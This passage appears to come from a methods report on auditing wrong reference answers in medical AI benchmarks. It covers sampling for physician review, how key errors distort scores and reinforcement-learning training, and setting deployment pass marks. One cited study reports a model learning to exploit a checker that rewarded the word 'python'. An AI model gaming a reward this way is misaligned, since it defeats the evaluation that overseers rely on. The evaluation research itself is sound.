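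The budget formula can account for harm through v. Suppose an opioid conversion has a 20% chance of being wrong and a body mass index calculation has a 90% chance. If clinicians judge an opioid error to be ten times as harmful, the opioid item scores 2.0 and comes before the body mass index item, which scores 0.9, but if they judge it to be only three times as harmful, it scores 0.6 and comes second. The team should publish its harm weights because physicians may dispute them.

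Clinicians could set one weight per calculator, which for MedCalc-Bench would take 55 judgements instead of 1,047. A program could then refine the ranking by checking whether the stored and recomputed answers fall on different sides of a clinical threshold, such as the high-risk cut-off in the LACE index. But physicians would correct fewer answers in total, and errors in low-risk calculators might remain for years.

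### Dividing 50 reviews

Suppose triage flags 286 of 1,047 items, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong, and the error rate across the benchmark is 27%. The flagged items then contain about 229 of the 283 wrong answers. The other 54 are among the 761 unflagged items, an error rate of about 7%. The maintainers do not know these error rates. They have 50 reviews, each assumed for now to take one reading.

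Physicians will find about 14 errors if they re-review 50 items chosen at random, and about 40 if they re-review 50 flagged items. But reviewing only flagged items gives them no information about the 761 unflagged items, which make up almost three-quarters of the benchmark.

They could instead review 35 flagged and 15 unflagged items. If all 15 unflagged answers prove correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among all unflagged items is still 18%, or about 138 wrong answers. At that rate, the chance of finding no errors in 15 items is (1 − 0.18)¹⁵, or about 5%. If the true rate were 7%, the chance would be about one in three.

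The mixed plan also gives an estimate for the whole benchmark. This is stratified sampling: the team divides the items into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all items. If 28 of the 35 flagged answers and 1 of the 15 unflagged ones are wrong, the estimate is

(286 ÷ 1,047) × 28/35 + (761 ÷ 1,047) × 1/15 = 26.7%

Simply dividing 29 errors by 50 reviews would give 58%, more than twice as high, because the team deliberately chose more flagged items.

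| Plan | Errors found, on average | 95% margin for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 14 | ±12 points |
| 50 flagged | 40 | No estimate |
| 35 flagged, 15 unflagged | 29 | ±10 points |
| 18 flagged, 32 unflagged | 17 | ±8 points |

The margins are approximate, especially where a plan includes few unflagged items. The last plan gives nearly the most precise estimate possible with 50 reviews split this way, but it finds 12 fewer errors than the 35–15 plan. Re-review is usually meant to improve the key, so the 35–15 plan is a sensible default. It finds twice as many errors as random choice and gives a slightly better estimate. A team that needs to publish an error rate should review more unflagged items.

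Even the most productive plan corrects only 40 of about 283 wrong answers. After the 35–15 plan, roughly 254 would remain, or 24% of the benchmark. The team should therefore use its first reviews to look for shared faults, and report both how many errors it has corrected and how many probably remain.

### Keeping the estimate honest

Stratified estimates are valid only if the team picks items at random within each group. If it reviews the 35 most suspicious of the 286 flagged items, their error rate will probably be higher than that of the other 251. The team can still review the most suspicious items if it puts them in a separate group, checks all of them, and samples the rest at random. The separate group adds no sampling error because every item in it is checked.

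*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) used a design of this kind to check whether faulty reference answers explained why models had failed on 845 cancer-treatment questions. Two oncologists independently checked 80 of them. The sample included all nine questions in one especially doubtful group and random draws from six others, with more from the groups that critics were most likely to question. Estimating an error rate for all 845 would require weighting the results by group size.

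The check of heart-guideline claims shows how much the weights can matter. A second AI judge had disputed some of the claims the system accepted. The expert reviewed a sample of 100 accepted claims and found errors in five. The error rate was 27.3% among the disputed claims and 2.2% among those chosen at random. The estimated weighted error rate for all 14,274 accepted claims was 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), because disputed claims were a small part of the total.

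*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review only the 20 questions that the fewest models solved and 20 of the 31 that every model solved. The second group is a useful comparison because it shows how often experts object to questions that give no cause for suspicion. But these were the first 20 by question number, and the numbering follows the alphabetical order of the contributing laboratories, so the sample may leave out some laboratories. The audit also gives no estimate of how often experts would object to the other 340 questions.

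Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine triage with a random sample. It starts from the triage result for every item and uses the physicians' reviews to correct it. Let fᵢ be 1 if triage flags item i and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if a physician finds the reference answer wrong and 0 if not. The estimated error rate is

average of f over all items + average of (y − f) over the reviewed items

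In the example, triage flags 27.3% of all items. Suppose physicians review a random sample of 50 items and find that 3 of the 14 flagged items have correct answers and 2 of the 36 unflagged items have wrong answers. The correction is (2 − 3) ÷ 50, or −2 percentage points, so the estimated share of items with wrong answers is 25.3%. The margin of error is about 9 points, compared with 12 when using the 50 reviews alone. A poor triage method would widen the margin but not bias the estimate.

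With a random sample, the team still finds only about 13 errors. It can find more by giving suspicious items a higher chance of selection. It then weights each reviewed item by one divided by that item's chance of selection, so an item with a 1-in-2 chance counts as 2 items in the correction and one with a 1-in-50 chance counts as 50. Stratified sampling is the simplest version of this method and is easier for outsiders to check.

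All of these estimates assume the physician's answer is correct. If physicians wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, an unflagged group with a true error rate of 7% will appear to have a rate of nearly 12%. Reviewers may also look harder for faults if they know that triage has flagged every item they see. Mixing in unflagged items without identifying them makes this less likely.

A second physician can check each item on which the first disagrees with the key, but a flagged item would then take about 1.8 readings on average and an unflagged one about 1.1. At the same 70–30 split, physicians would cover about 32 items in 50 readings and find about 18 errors instead of 29.

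## What wrong answers do to test scores and to training

One round of physician review leaves many wrong answers in an answer key as large as MedCalc-Bench's, and people keep using the benchmark while those errors remain. If the errors are unrelated to the mistakes of the models being tested, simple arithmetic gives their effect on a test score. Their effect on training is harder to predict and has to be measured by experiment.

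### The effect on a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong reference answer. Let a be the share of correctly keyed items that a model gets right, and c the chance that its output matches a wrong reference answer. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + ce

The first term is credit for correct answers, and the second is credit for repeating mistakes in the key. Ye and colleagues estimate that e is at least 0.27 for MedCalc-Bench. At e = 0.27, a model with a = 0.90 and c = 0.05 would score 0.657 + 0.014, or 67%. A perfect model could not score above 73%, because it would never match a wrong answer in the key.

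The 90% model appears to fail a third of the items, but more than three-quarters of those apparent failures are on items with a wrong key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of older, general benchmarks and measured how many of models' apparent errors were due to faults in the benchmark. The share was 5% on high-school mathematics, 48% on the school problems of GSM8K and 91% on HotpotQA, a reading test. They inspected only questions that at least one model missed, so they would have overlooked any wrong key that every model agreed with. Models still made about five real errors each on the cleaned GSM8K sample of 274 questions, so it is risky to dismiss a strong model's last few misses as noise.

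Calculating a model's true accuracy from its score requires c, the share of wrongly keyed items on which the model is marked correct, and c is usually unknown. If the share of wrongly keyed items, e, is 0.27 and a model scores 67%, its accuracy on correctly keyed items is 92% if c is 0 and 84% if c is 0.2. Measuring c requires finding the right answers to the wrongly keyed items, and a team that has those answers can correct the key.

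If c is the same for every model, the errors shrink all score gaps between models to 73% of their true size but leave the ranking unchanged.

### When errors favour some models

Models can differ in c, because matching a wrong answer means making the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. GPT-4 extracted the values for MedCalc-Bench, so a model that misreads a note the way GPT-4 did will be marked correct.

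Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The same formula applies to a benchmark of yes/no questions if we treat the answer key's author as the first model. Suppose the key is wrong on 27% of items and the tested model on 10%. The last row below uses the average correlation of about 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues found between the text answers of pairs of models.

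| Tested model | a | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| 90% accurate, mistakes unrelated to the key's | 90% | 10% | 68% |
| 90% accurate, correlation of 0.25 with the key's mistakes | 95% | 22% | 75% |

The last two models are equally accurate, but shared mistakes raise one model's score by 7 points, above a perfect model's score. The effect should be smaller for numerical answers, because two wrong models can give different numbers. It could still be large when a mistake, such as using an outdated conversion factor, leads to one particular number.

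Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. On one set of results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has described any link between the two models.

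Even a small share of faulty items can change a ranking when models score close together. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from third lowest to second on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised. Leading models score around 95% on GSM8K, so a handful of questions can separate the highest-ranked model from the lowest. DeepSeek-R1 missed one question in Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned sample. This example doesn't show that shared mistakes caused the original ranking. Of the 27 faults in the sample of 300, 26 were badly written questions and one was a wrong answer, and grading faults may also have affected the ranking.

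### Re-grading frontier models

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 MedCalc-Bench items for which they had a recomputed answer. The models could search the web and run code. They scored 62.5%, 65.7%, 67.8% and 69.4% against the original key, and the same outputs scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected key.

The original and recomputed answers conflict on 286 of the 887 items (32%), so a model that agreed with every recomputed answer would score about 68% on the original key. One model scored 69.4% on that key, which means it must have matched the original answer on at least 15 of the conflicting items. Some of those matches were probably correct, since physicians agreed with the original answer on 10 of the 50 conflicting items they checked.

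Most answers in the corrected key come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that recomputed them without seeing the originals. A tested model that misreads notes in the same way as Gemini will therefore score higher, just as one that resembles GPT-4 scores higher on the original key. Ye and colleagues required several runs of Gemini to agree, which removes random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

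The physicians agreed with Gemini on 37 of the 50 contested items they answered, which gives a rough limit on how much this matters. If the other 236 contested items are similar, about 61 recomputed answers are wrong, or 7% of the 887. If a tested model matched all of them, removing that credit would still leave a rise of 9 to 16 points. Shared mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, but they could reorder models that score within 7 points of each other. The estimate depends on the 50 items being typical, but Ye and colleagues drew them from the items where the two keys differed most.

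Having another company's model write the answer key may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on how often each model errs, and a model from another family may make more mistakes. Physicians' answers to a random sample of items are a better check because they do not depend on any model.

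### How training uses the answer key

Ye and colleagues also tested what wrong answers do to a model trained on them. They used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares a model's attempts at an item with one another:

1. The model writes eight attempts at the same item.
2. A program gives each attempt 0.1 points if it can read the final answer and another 0.9 if that answer matches the reference answer.
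3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

The coma patient's correct score is 8, but the stored score is 12 because the script counted movement twice. Suppose six attempts give 8 and two give 12 by also counting movement twice.

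| Attempts | Advantage if the key has 12 | Advantage if the key has 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Six that answer 8 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| Two that answer 12 | +0.675 | −0.675 |

With the wrong key, training makes double-counting more likely, and the rarer the mistake is within the group, the larger the push towards it.

If the model answers 8 in all eight attempts, each attempt earns 0.1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the item. A wrong answer in the key can therefore reinforce a mistake only if the model sometimes produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such answers "active" noisy labels and the rest "inactive". The anion gap of −2.75 is probably inactive for most models, because few would use a haemoglobin level as albumin. Forgetting a criterion or using an old formula is a more natural mistake, so a key that contains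 either error is more likely to do harm.

### The Qwen3-8B experiment

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the same 4,593 items from the MedCalc-Bench training split. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. The prompts, settings, random seed and item order were identical, so the difference in results comes from the answers.

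| Test | Trained on recomputed answers | Trained on original answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, physicians' answers | 51.9% | 38.4% |
| 887 items, recomputed answers | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| MedQA | 78.4–79.2% | 78.2% |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | 63.1–64.1% | 62.9–63.0% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 63.0–64.2% | 61.6–62.3% |

The ranges cover two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. Across the last three tests, the copy trained on recomputed answers scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher, about 1 point on average.

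Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' items, so training on even the flawed key helped, though correct answers would have helped more. The model learned to calculate from the many items that the key had right, and some of the gain may have come from learning to give answers that the program could read.

### How far the result goes

The 13.5-point gap on the physicians' items is about 7 items out of 50. Ye and colleagues give a 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, but they based it on repeated measurements of the same two models late in training, so it does not account for how the gap might change with a different set of 50 items. If, for example, one model was right on 10 items that the other got wrong, and wrong on 3 that the other got right, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The true gap could then be anywhere from close to zero to about twice the measured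 one.

The effect is also larger on these 50 items than on the whole benchmark, because they come from the items where the two keys disagree most. If the gap were 13.5 points on all contested items and zero on the rest, it would be about 4 points over the full test split.

The 887-item comparison has enough items but favours the copy trained on recomputed answers, because Gemini wrote both its training answers and the test answers. That copy could learn Gemini's tendencies, such as which visit's values to use, and score points for them whether or not physicians would agree. If the two copies differed only on the 286 contested items, the overall gap of nearly 9 points would mean a gap of 27 points on those items, twice the gap measured against physicians. This suggests that some of the advantage comes from resembling Gemini.

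Abstention could explain another part of the gap. The original key never rewards abstention, while the recomputed key rewards it on 5.7% of the training items and requires it on 7.4% of the 887 test items. If one copy learned to abstain on all of those test items and the other on none, that alone would produce a gap of 7.4 points. Learning when to abstain is valuable, but it is a different skill from calculating more accurately. Separate results for answerable and unanswerable items would show how much each skill contributed.

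The two later MedCalc-Bench releases and MedQA are fairer tests because Gemini did not write their answer keys. Results on them suggest a benefit of a point or two at most, but could understate it because the later releases may have kept some of the original key's mistakes and MedQA tests a different skill.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine combinations of two training settings, and the copy trained on recomputed answers did better each time. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but every run used the same 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models might be less affected by the errors, or might learn them faster.

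A more decisive test would use several models and a random sample of items with physicians' answers. If the trained copies disagreed on a quarter of the items, as in the example above, the test would need roughly 600 items to distinguish a 4-point gap from zero. At the 565 seconds per diagnostic case used earlier, physicians would need about 94 hours to answer them.

### Other studies of wrong rewards

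Other research on wrong rewards mostly concerns mathematics and programming, and its results look contradictory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theory in which random errors mainly slow learning down. It defines

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts rewarded) − (share of right attempts refused)

and finds that while J is above zero, the model should reach the same result more slowly. A key that is wrong on 27% of items refuses 27% of right attempts and rewards few wrong ones, so J would be around 0.7. By this theory, the flawed MedCalc-Bench key should only delay learning.

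Errors in an answer key are not random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python", and the model learned to exploit this, ending at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

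MedCalc-Bench's faults probably lie between these extremes. A model can't learn a general rule from a misread value, but a faulty script repeatedly rewards the same wrong method, so the model can learn to use it. Learning that method won't spoil the model's other calculations the way the "python" loophole did.

The closest parallel to the medical experiment is *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang corrected by hand 372 of 600 training items in which a model must turn a question into a database query. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones. A separate group had corrected the test items, which avoids training and testing on the same author's answers. The study therefore supports the direction of the medical result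 and extends it to much larger models. But 62% of its training answers were wrong, more than twice the estimate for MedCalc-Bench.

Zhu and Kang also trained a model on mathematics problems, using its own wrong answers in the answer key. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were, and every level of error they tested reduced accuracy. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not help, even when they gave it the true error rate.

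Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a milder conclusion. They replaced some correct answers with the model's most common wrong one. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of answers wrong as with none wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%. Llama learned the wrong answers almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

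These findings conflict less than they appear to, since a loss of a point or two could count as "nearly as well" in one study and as measurable harm in the other. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were right, which makes models look more tolerant of errors than they are. Some of Rahman and colleagues' supposedly wrong answers may also have been right.

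Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Qwen family of models, which was used in the medical experiment and in 44 of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model. If about 27% of the answers in a key are wrong, it is reasonable to expect a model trained on it to lose a few points overall, and more on calculators whose scripts are faulty. A developer who plans to train on such a key should repair the scripts first, because this removes the mistakes a model can most easily learn and takes little physician time.

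## Setting a pass mark when some answers may be wrong

A deployment gate is a rule that a model may go into use only if it reaches a stated test score. An error of a few points can change whether a model passes, though the same error may not matter to a researcher comparing training methods. An organisation that sets a gate needs a threshold fixed before testing, an interval showing how far the score could be from the model's true accuracy, and a rule for scores too close to the threshold to decide.

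### Thresholds and intervals

The pass mark has to be set before the model is scored, because anyone who has seen the score can pick a pass mark that gives the result they want. If a model's true accuracy probably lies between 87% and 96%, it passes with a pass mark of 85% and fails with one of 97%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims that smaller, cheaper versions of models keep their accuracy, and found no source that stated in advance how large a loss would be acceptable.

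An interval is necessary because a different set of questions on the same subject would give a slightly different score. The Wilson interval suits small benchmarks. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 127 correct answers out of 137, p is 0.927 and the calculation is

(0.927 + 0.014 ± 0.046) ÷ 1.028 = 0.871 to 0.960

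The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 88.3% to 97.1%, which is too optimistic at both ends. It fails for a model that gets 20 out of 20, giving an interval of 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and the Wilson interval did better.

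A model passes if the whole interval is above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat a model as unsafe until the data show that its failure rate is below the limit, so an undecided model does not get approval. This is a sensible default for clinical use, although it makes some good models wait for more testing.

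For n items and a threshold t, the Wilson interval excludes t when the number of correct answers differs from nt by more than 1.96√(nt(1 − t)). With 137 items and a 95% threshold, the number of correct answers must differ from 130.15 by more than 5.00.

### The AusClinBench verdict

Epstein planned a verdict of this kind for AusClinBench, the test of Australian clinical rules. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 scored questions right (92.7%). Its interval of 87.1% to 96.0% contains the 95% threshold, so the verdict is undecided.

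| Threshold | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer correct | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer correct | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

Epstein's rule for an undecided result is to add questions. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would be enough to show that it fails. The number comes from

n = 3.84 × t(1 − t) ÷ (p − t)²

By the same formula, a model that scored 97% would need a benchmark of about 460 questions to pass. A benchmark of 142 questions is therefore too small for a 95% pass mark unless a model is nearly perfect or clearly below the standard.

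The July 2026 plan set the threshold at 90%. Epstein raised it to 95% in September, after seeing the results of release 1.2, arguing that one error in ten is too many for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. The clinical argument is reasonable, but the timing weakens it. Raising the threshold moved the leading model from 4 to 9 correct answers short of a pass, and from 11 to only 2 above a fail. Epstein discloses that a "models fail" verdict would continue the project and that the attention could benefit Epstein's consultancy. The change has not yet affected the verdict, which is undecided at either threshold.

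Other features of the rule make its verdicts less reliable than a 95% interval suggests:

- **The best of many models.** Epstein applies the rule to whichever model scores highest, and that score is more likely than the others to be high by luck. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 95% has about a 0.7% chance of getting 136 or more right. With 28 such models and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is nearly one in five.
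- **Repeated testing.** The rule sets no maximum number of questions. If Epstein checks the verdict after each addition, a borderline model gets several chances to cross a boundary by luck.
- **Variation between runs.** At the 2.8% difference between Epstein's two runs of one model, about four of 137 answers would change, although changes in opposite directions may cancel out.

An organisation can avoid these problems by naming the model, the number of items and the number of runs before it tests.

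An overall score can also hide a weak subject. GPT-6 Astra Pro correctly answered 19 of the 24 questions (79.2%) on authority to prescribe subsidised medicines. The interval is 59.5% to 90.8%, so the model fails the 95% standard on this subject. The finding is less secure than it looks because nobody planned the comparison in advance, but a prescribing tool should still have to meet a separate threshold on prescribing questions. Any subject with its own threshold needs enough items. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and AusClinBench has only 13 on professional regulation.

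### How many wrong keys a verdict can survive

The interval allows for the choice of questions but assumes that every reference answer is correct. To see how much a verdict depends on the key, let k be the number of items the program marked right, F the highest number that fails and P the lowest that passes. Then:

- a pass turns undecided if more than k − P of the items marked right have wrong keys
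- a fail turns undecided if the model was right on more than F − k of the items marked wrong
- an undecided result becomes a fail after k − F corrections against the model, or a pass after P − k corrections in its favour.

For GPT-6 Astra Pro, k − F is 127 − 125 = 2 and P − k is 136 − 127 = 9. If the answer key were wrong on two of the questions the model was marked correct on, the verdict would become a fail, with an interval of 85.3% to 94.9%. To pass, the model would need to have been right on nine of the ten questions it was marked wrong on.

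Before Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever answer, the model had 126 correct answers, and it would have failed if the answer key had been wrong on just one of them. That correction alone raised the number of questions needed to confirm a fail from about 205 to about 350.

Two wrong keys would not be surprising. If each of the 127 matched answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 36%. Epstein wrote all 142 keys and has already corrected two of them.

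Physicians should therefore start with the 127 questions the model got right, rather than with its failures as is usual, because two corrections there would change the verdict. They should first check the questions where other strong models give a different answer from the key. A physician who finds two errors in the key can stop, unless corrections to the ten questions the model missed might offset them. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than two errors, physicians would have to check 99 of the 127 at random and find none, so they might as well check them all. That should still take less work than writing and checking about 210 new questions.

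Even if the existing keys proved correct, new questions would still be necessary because the interval would still contain 95%. But adding questions reduces only sampling uncertainty. If 2% of the keys are wrong, about 2% will still be wrong in a benchmark ten times as large, and those errors will matter more because the interval is narrower.

### The bias from reviewing only failures

If physicians review only the items that a model fails, their corrections can raise its score but never lower it. They find every item where the model was right and the key was wrong, but they don't see the items where the model's answer matched a wrong key.

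The bias also affects comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate on a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong keys. On those 50 items, each model gives the true answer to 40 and matches the wrong key on the other 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. The team reviews every item on which A is marked wrong and corrects 40 keys.

| Credit on the 50 faulty items | Model A | Model B |
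|---|---|---|
| Deserved | 40 | 40 |
| After reviewing only A's failures | 50 | 34 |

A keeps 10 unearned points. B gets credit for 32 of the 40 corrected items and 2 of the 10 that nobody reviewed. The scores of two equally good models now differ by 16 items, or 1.6 percentage points, which could put one above a pass mark and the other below it.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this practice discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an imperfect older one, rechecks only the patients on whom they disagree, and assumes that the tests are right whenever they agree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against this because two tests can agree and both be wrong. It says that an unbiased estimate requires rechecking at least some of the patients on whom the tests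 agree. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports the same objection.

Benchmark audits often have this weakness. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of questions about long documents, all the corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but been marked wrong on. The team acknowledges that the overall error rate remains unmeasured. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a broader audit of Arabic benchmarks, which covered every item that at least one of several strong models missed. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, including 18.2% of MedAraBench, a medical benchmark. Like the audit by Vendrow and colleagues, it could not find a wrong answer in the key if every model gave that same answer.

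These audits can still be worthwhile when faults are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to the benchmark or the grading and only 4 to the models. After the team removed faulty questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. An increase that large cannot be mostly bias. But with a 95% pass mark, a bias of only a point or two can change whether a model passes, so a team that reviews failures should also review a random sample of the items the model got right.

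### Adjusting the pass mark for a known error rate

If a team knows how often its key is wrong, it can adjust the pass mark instead of correcting every item. Feng and colleagues derived a method for language-model graders that sometimes make mistakes, and the same arithmetic works for an answer key. Let m be the chance that the program marks a right answer wrong, d the chance that it marks a wrong answer wrong, and α the highest acceptable failure rate. A model exactly at the limit will have a measured failure rate of

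α′ = m + (d − m)α

With m = 5%, d = 95% and α = 5%, α′ is 9.5%, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 90.5% and fail a pass mark of 95%.

The team has to estimate m and d from a sample, which adds uncertainty. Suppose physicians check 200 of the model's answers and find 180 right and 20 wrong. The program had marked as wrong 9 of the 180 right answers and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. If the full test has 1,047 items, Feng and colleagues' formula puts the pass mark at 93.5%, which keeps the chance of approving a model at the limit to about 5%. If the team knew m and d exactly, the pass mark would be 92.0%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of physician checks, so adding checks would reduce it more than lengthening the test.

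The physicians should check answers from the model under test. A model that shares the key's mistakes has a lower d than other models, so a pass mark based on other models' answers would be too lenient.

### Confident errors and credit for abstention

Accuracy scores count declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. The difference matters in a clinic because staff can refer a declined question to a person, while a confident error may go unnoticed. Epstein counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the model did not use the option to decline. Across the 28 models, confident errors ranged from 6.6% to 47.8% of answers.

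One way to combine the two is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a confident error. Answering then raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. The last two columns of the table below apply these penalties to Epstein's results, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Declined | Confident errors | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
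|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 86.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 66.4% | 0.7% | 32.8% | 33.6 | −32.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 14.7% | 23.5% | 38.3 | −8.7 |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 19.2 | −61.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 29.9 | −19.7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite is more accurate than Kimi K2.6 but scores lower with either penalty. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the least accurate of the five but comes third with a penalty of 3. These comparisons are rough because nobody checked whether the models declined the right questions, and because Epstein ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through a different service, whose settings may have affected how often it declined.

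With a penalty of 3, a model that declined every question would score 0, which is better than four of these five models. A gate therefore also needs a minimum accuracy or a limit on declining. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) measured the trade-off by telling four models to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite diagnosis when they had too little. Overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, but correct diagnoses on cases with complete information also fell, from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop in correct diagnoses was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

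The measured benefit also depended on the grader. Overconfident answers fell by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, graded the responses, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same ones. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the responses that only GPT-5.4-nano had marked unsafe. They were able to judge 46 of these and considered all of them safe. A limit such as "no more than 10% overconfident answers" therefore means little unless the gate specifies which grader to use and physicians have checked that grader.

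AusClinBench avoids this problem with a fixed option to decline, and it includes a small test of whether models use that option well. Five questions concern points on which the guideline gives no instruction, so the right response is to say so. Models gave an instruction anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%). Epstein paired each of these questions with a settled one on the same topic, and a model gets credit only for handling both correctly, so it cannot do well by always declining or by never declining. Only 23 of the 140 pairs earned credit.

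### Weighting errors by harm

A team can also use the harm weights that help it choose items for review to score models. Harm-weighted scoring adds up the weights of a model's wrong answers, so a pass mark can limit total harm as well as the number of errors. This is easiest with multiple-choice questions, because clinicians can label the harm of every option before any model is tested.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, did this for RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only radiology questions. A radiologist marked an option as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. The study also counted "dangerous overconfidence", which means choosing a harmful wrong option and giving much the same answer when asked repeatedly. Thirty-four models answered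 every question under six conditions:

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
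| Clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search was 2.1 points more accurate than the single search, but high-risk errors rose by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3. Compared with giving models only the question, the multi-step search raised accuracy by 4.6 points and left average dangerous overconfidence unchanged, although overconfidence worsened in 18 models and improved in 14. The multi-step search would do better under a pass mark based on accuracy, but the single search does less total harm if a high-risk error counts more than about four times as much as an ordinary one.

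Still, accuracy and safety diverged less than the paper's title suggests. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of all errors in every condition, so a large gain in accuracy brought a large fall in high-risk errors. The clearest example is the clinician's explanation, though no real product could match it because the radiologist wrote it knowing the correct answer. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety mainly when choosing between systems with similar scores.

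Asking a model the same question repeatedly is not a dependable way to catch dangerous answers. When given only the question, the models had an average consistency score of 87.8% on high-risk errors, compared with 94.9% on correct answers.

Measuring rare errors also requires a large test. Wind and colleagues describe a safe region with at least 90% accuracy and at most 5% high-risk errors. On a 200-question test, a model can make at most 3 high-risk errors if a Wilson interval is to show that its rate is below 5%. The models averaged about 5 such errors even with the clinician's explanation, so a typical result would not settle whether the rate is below 5%.

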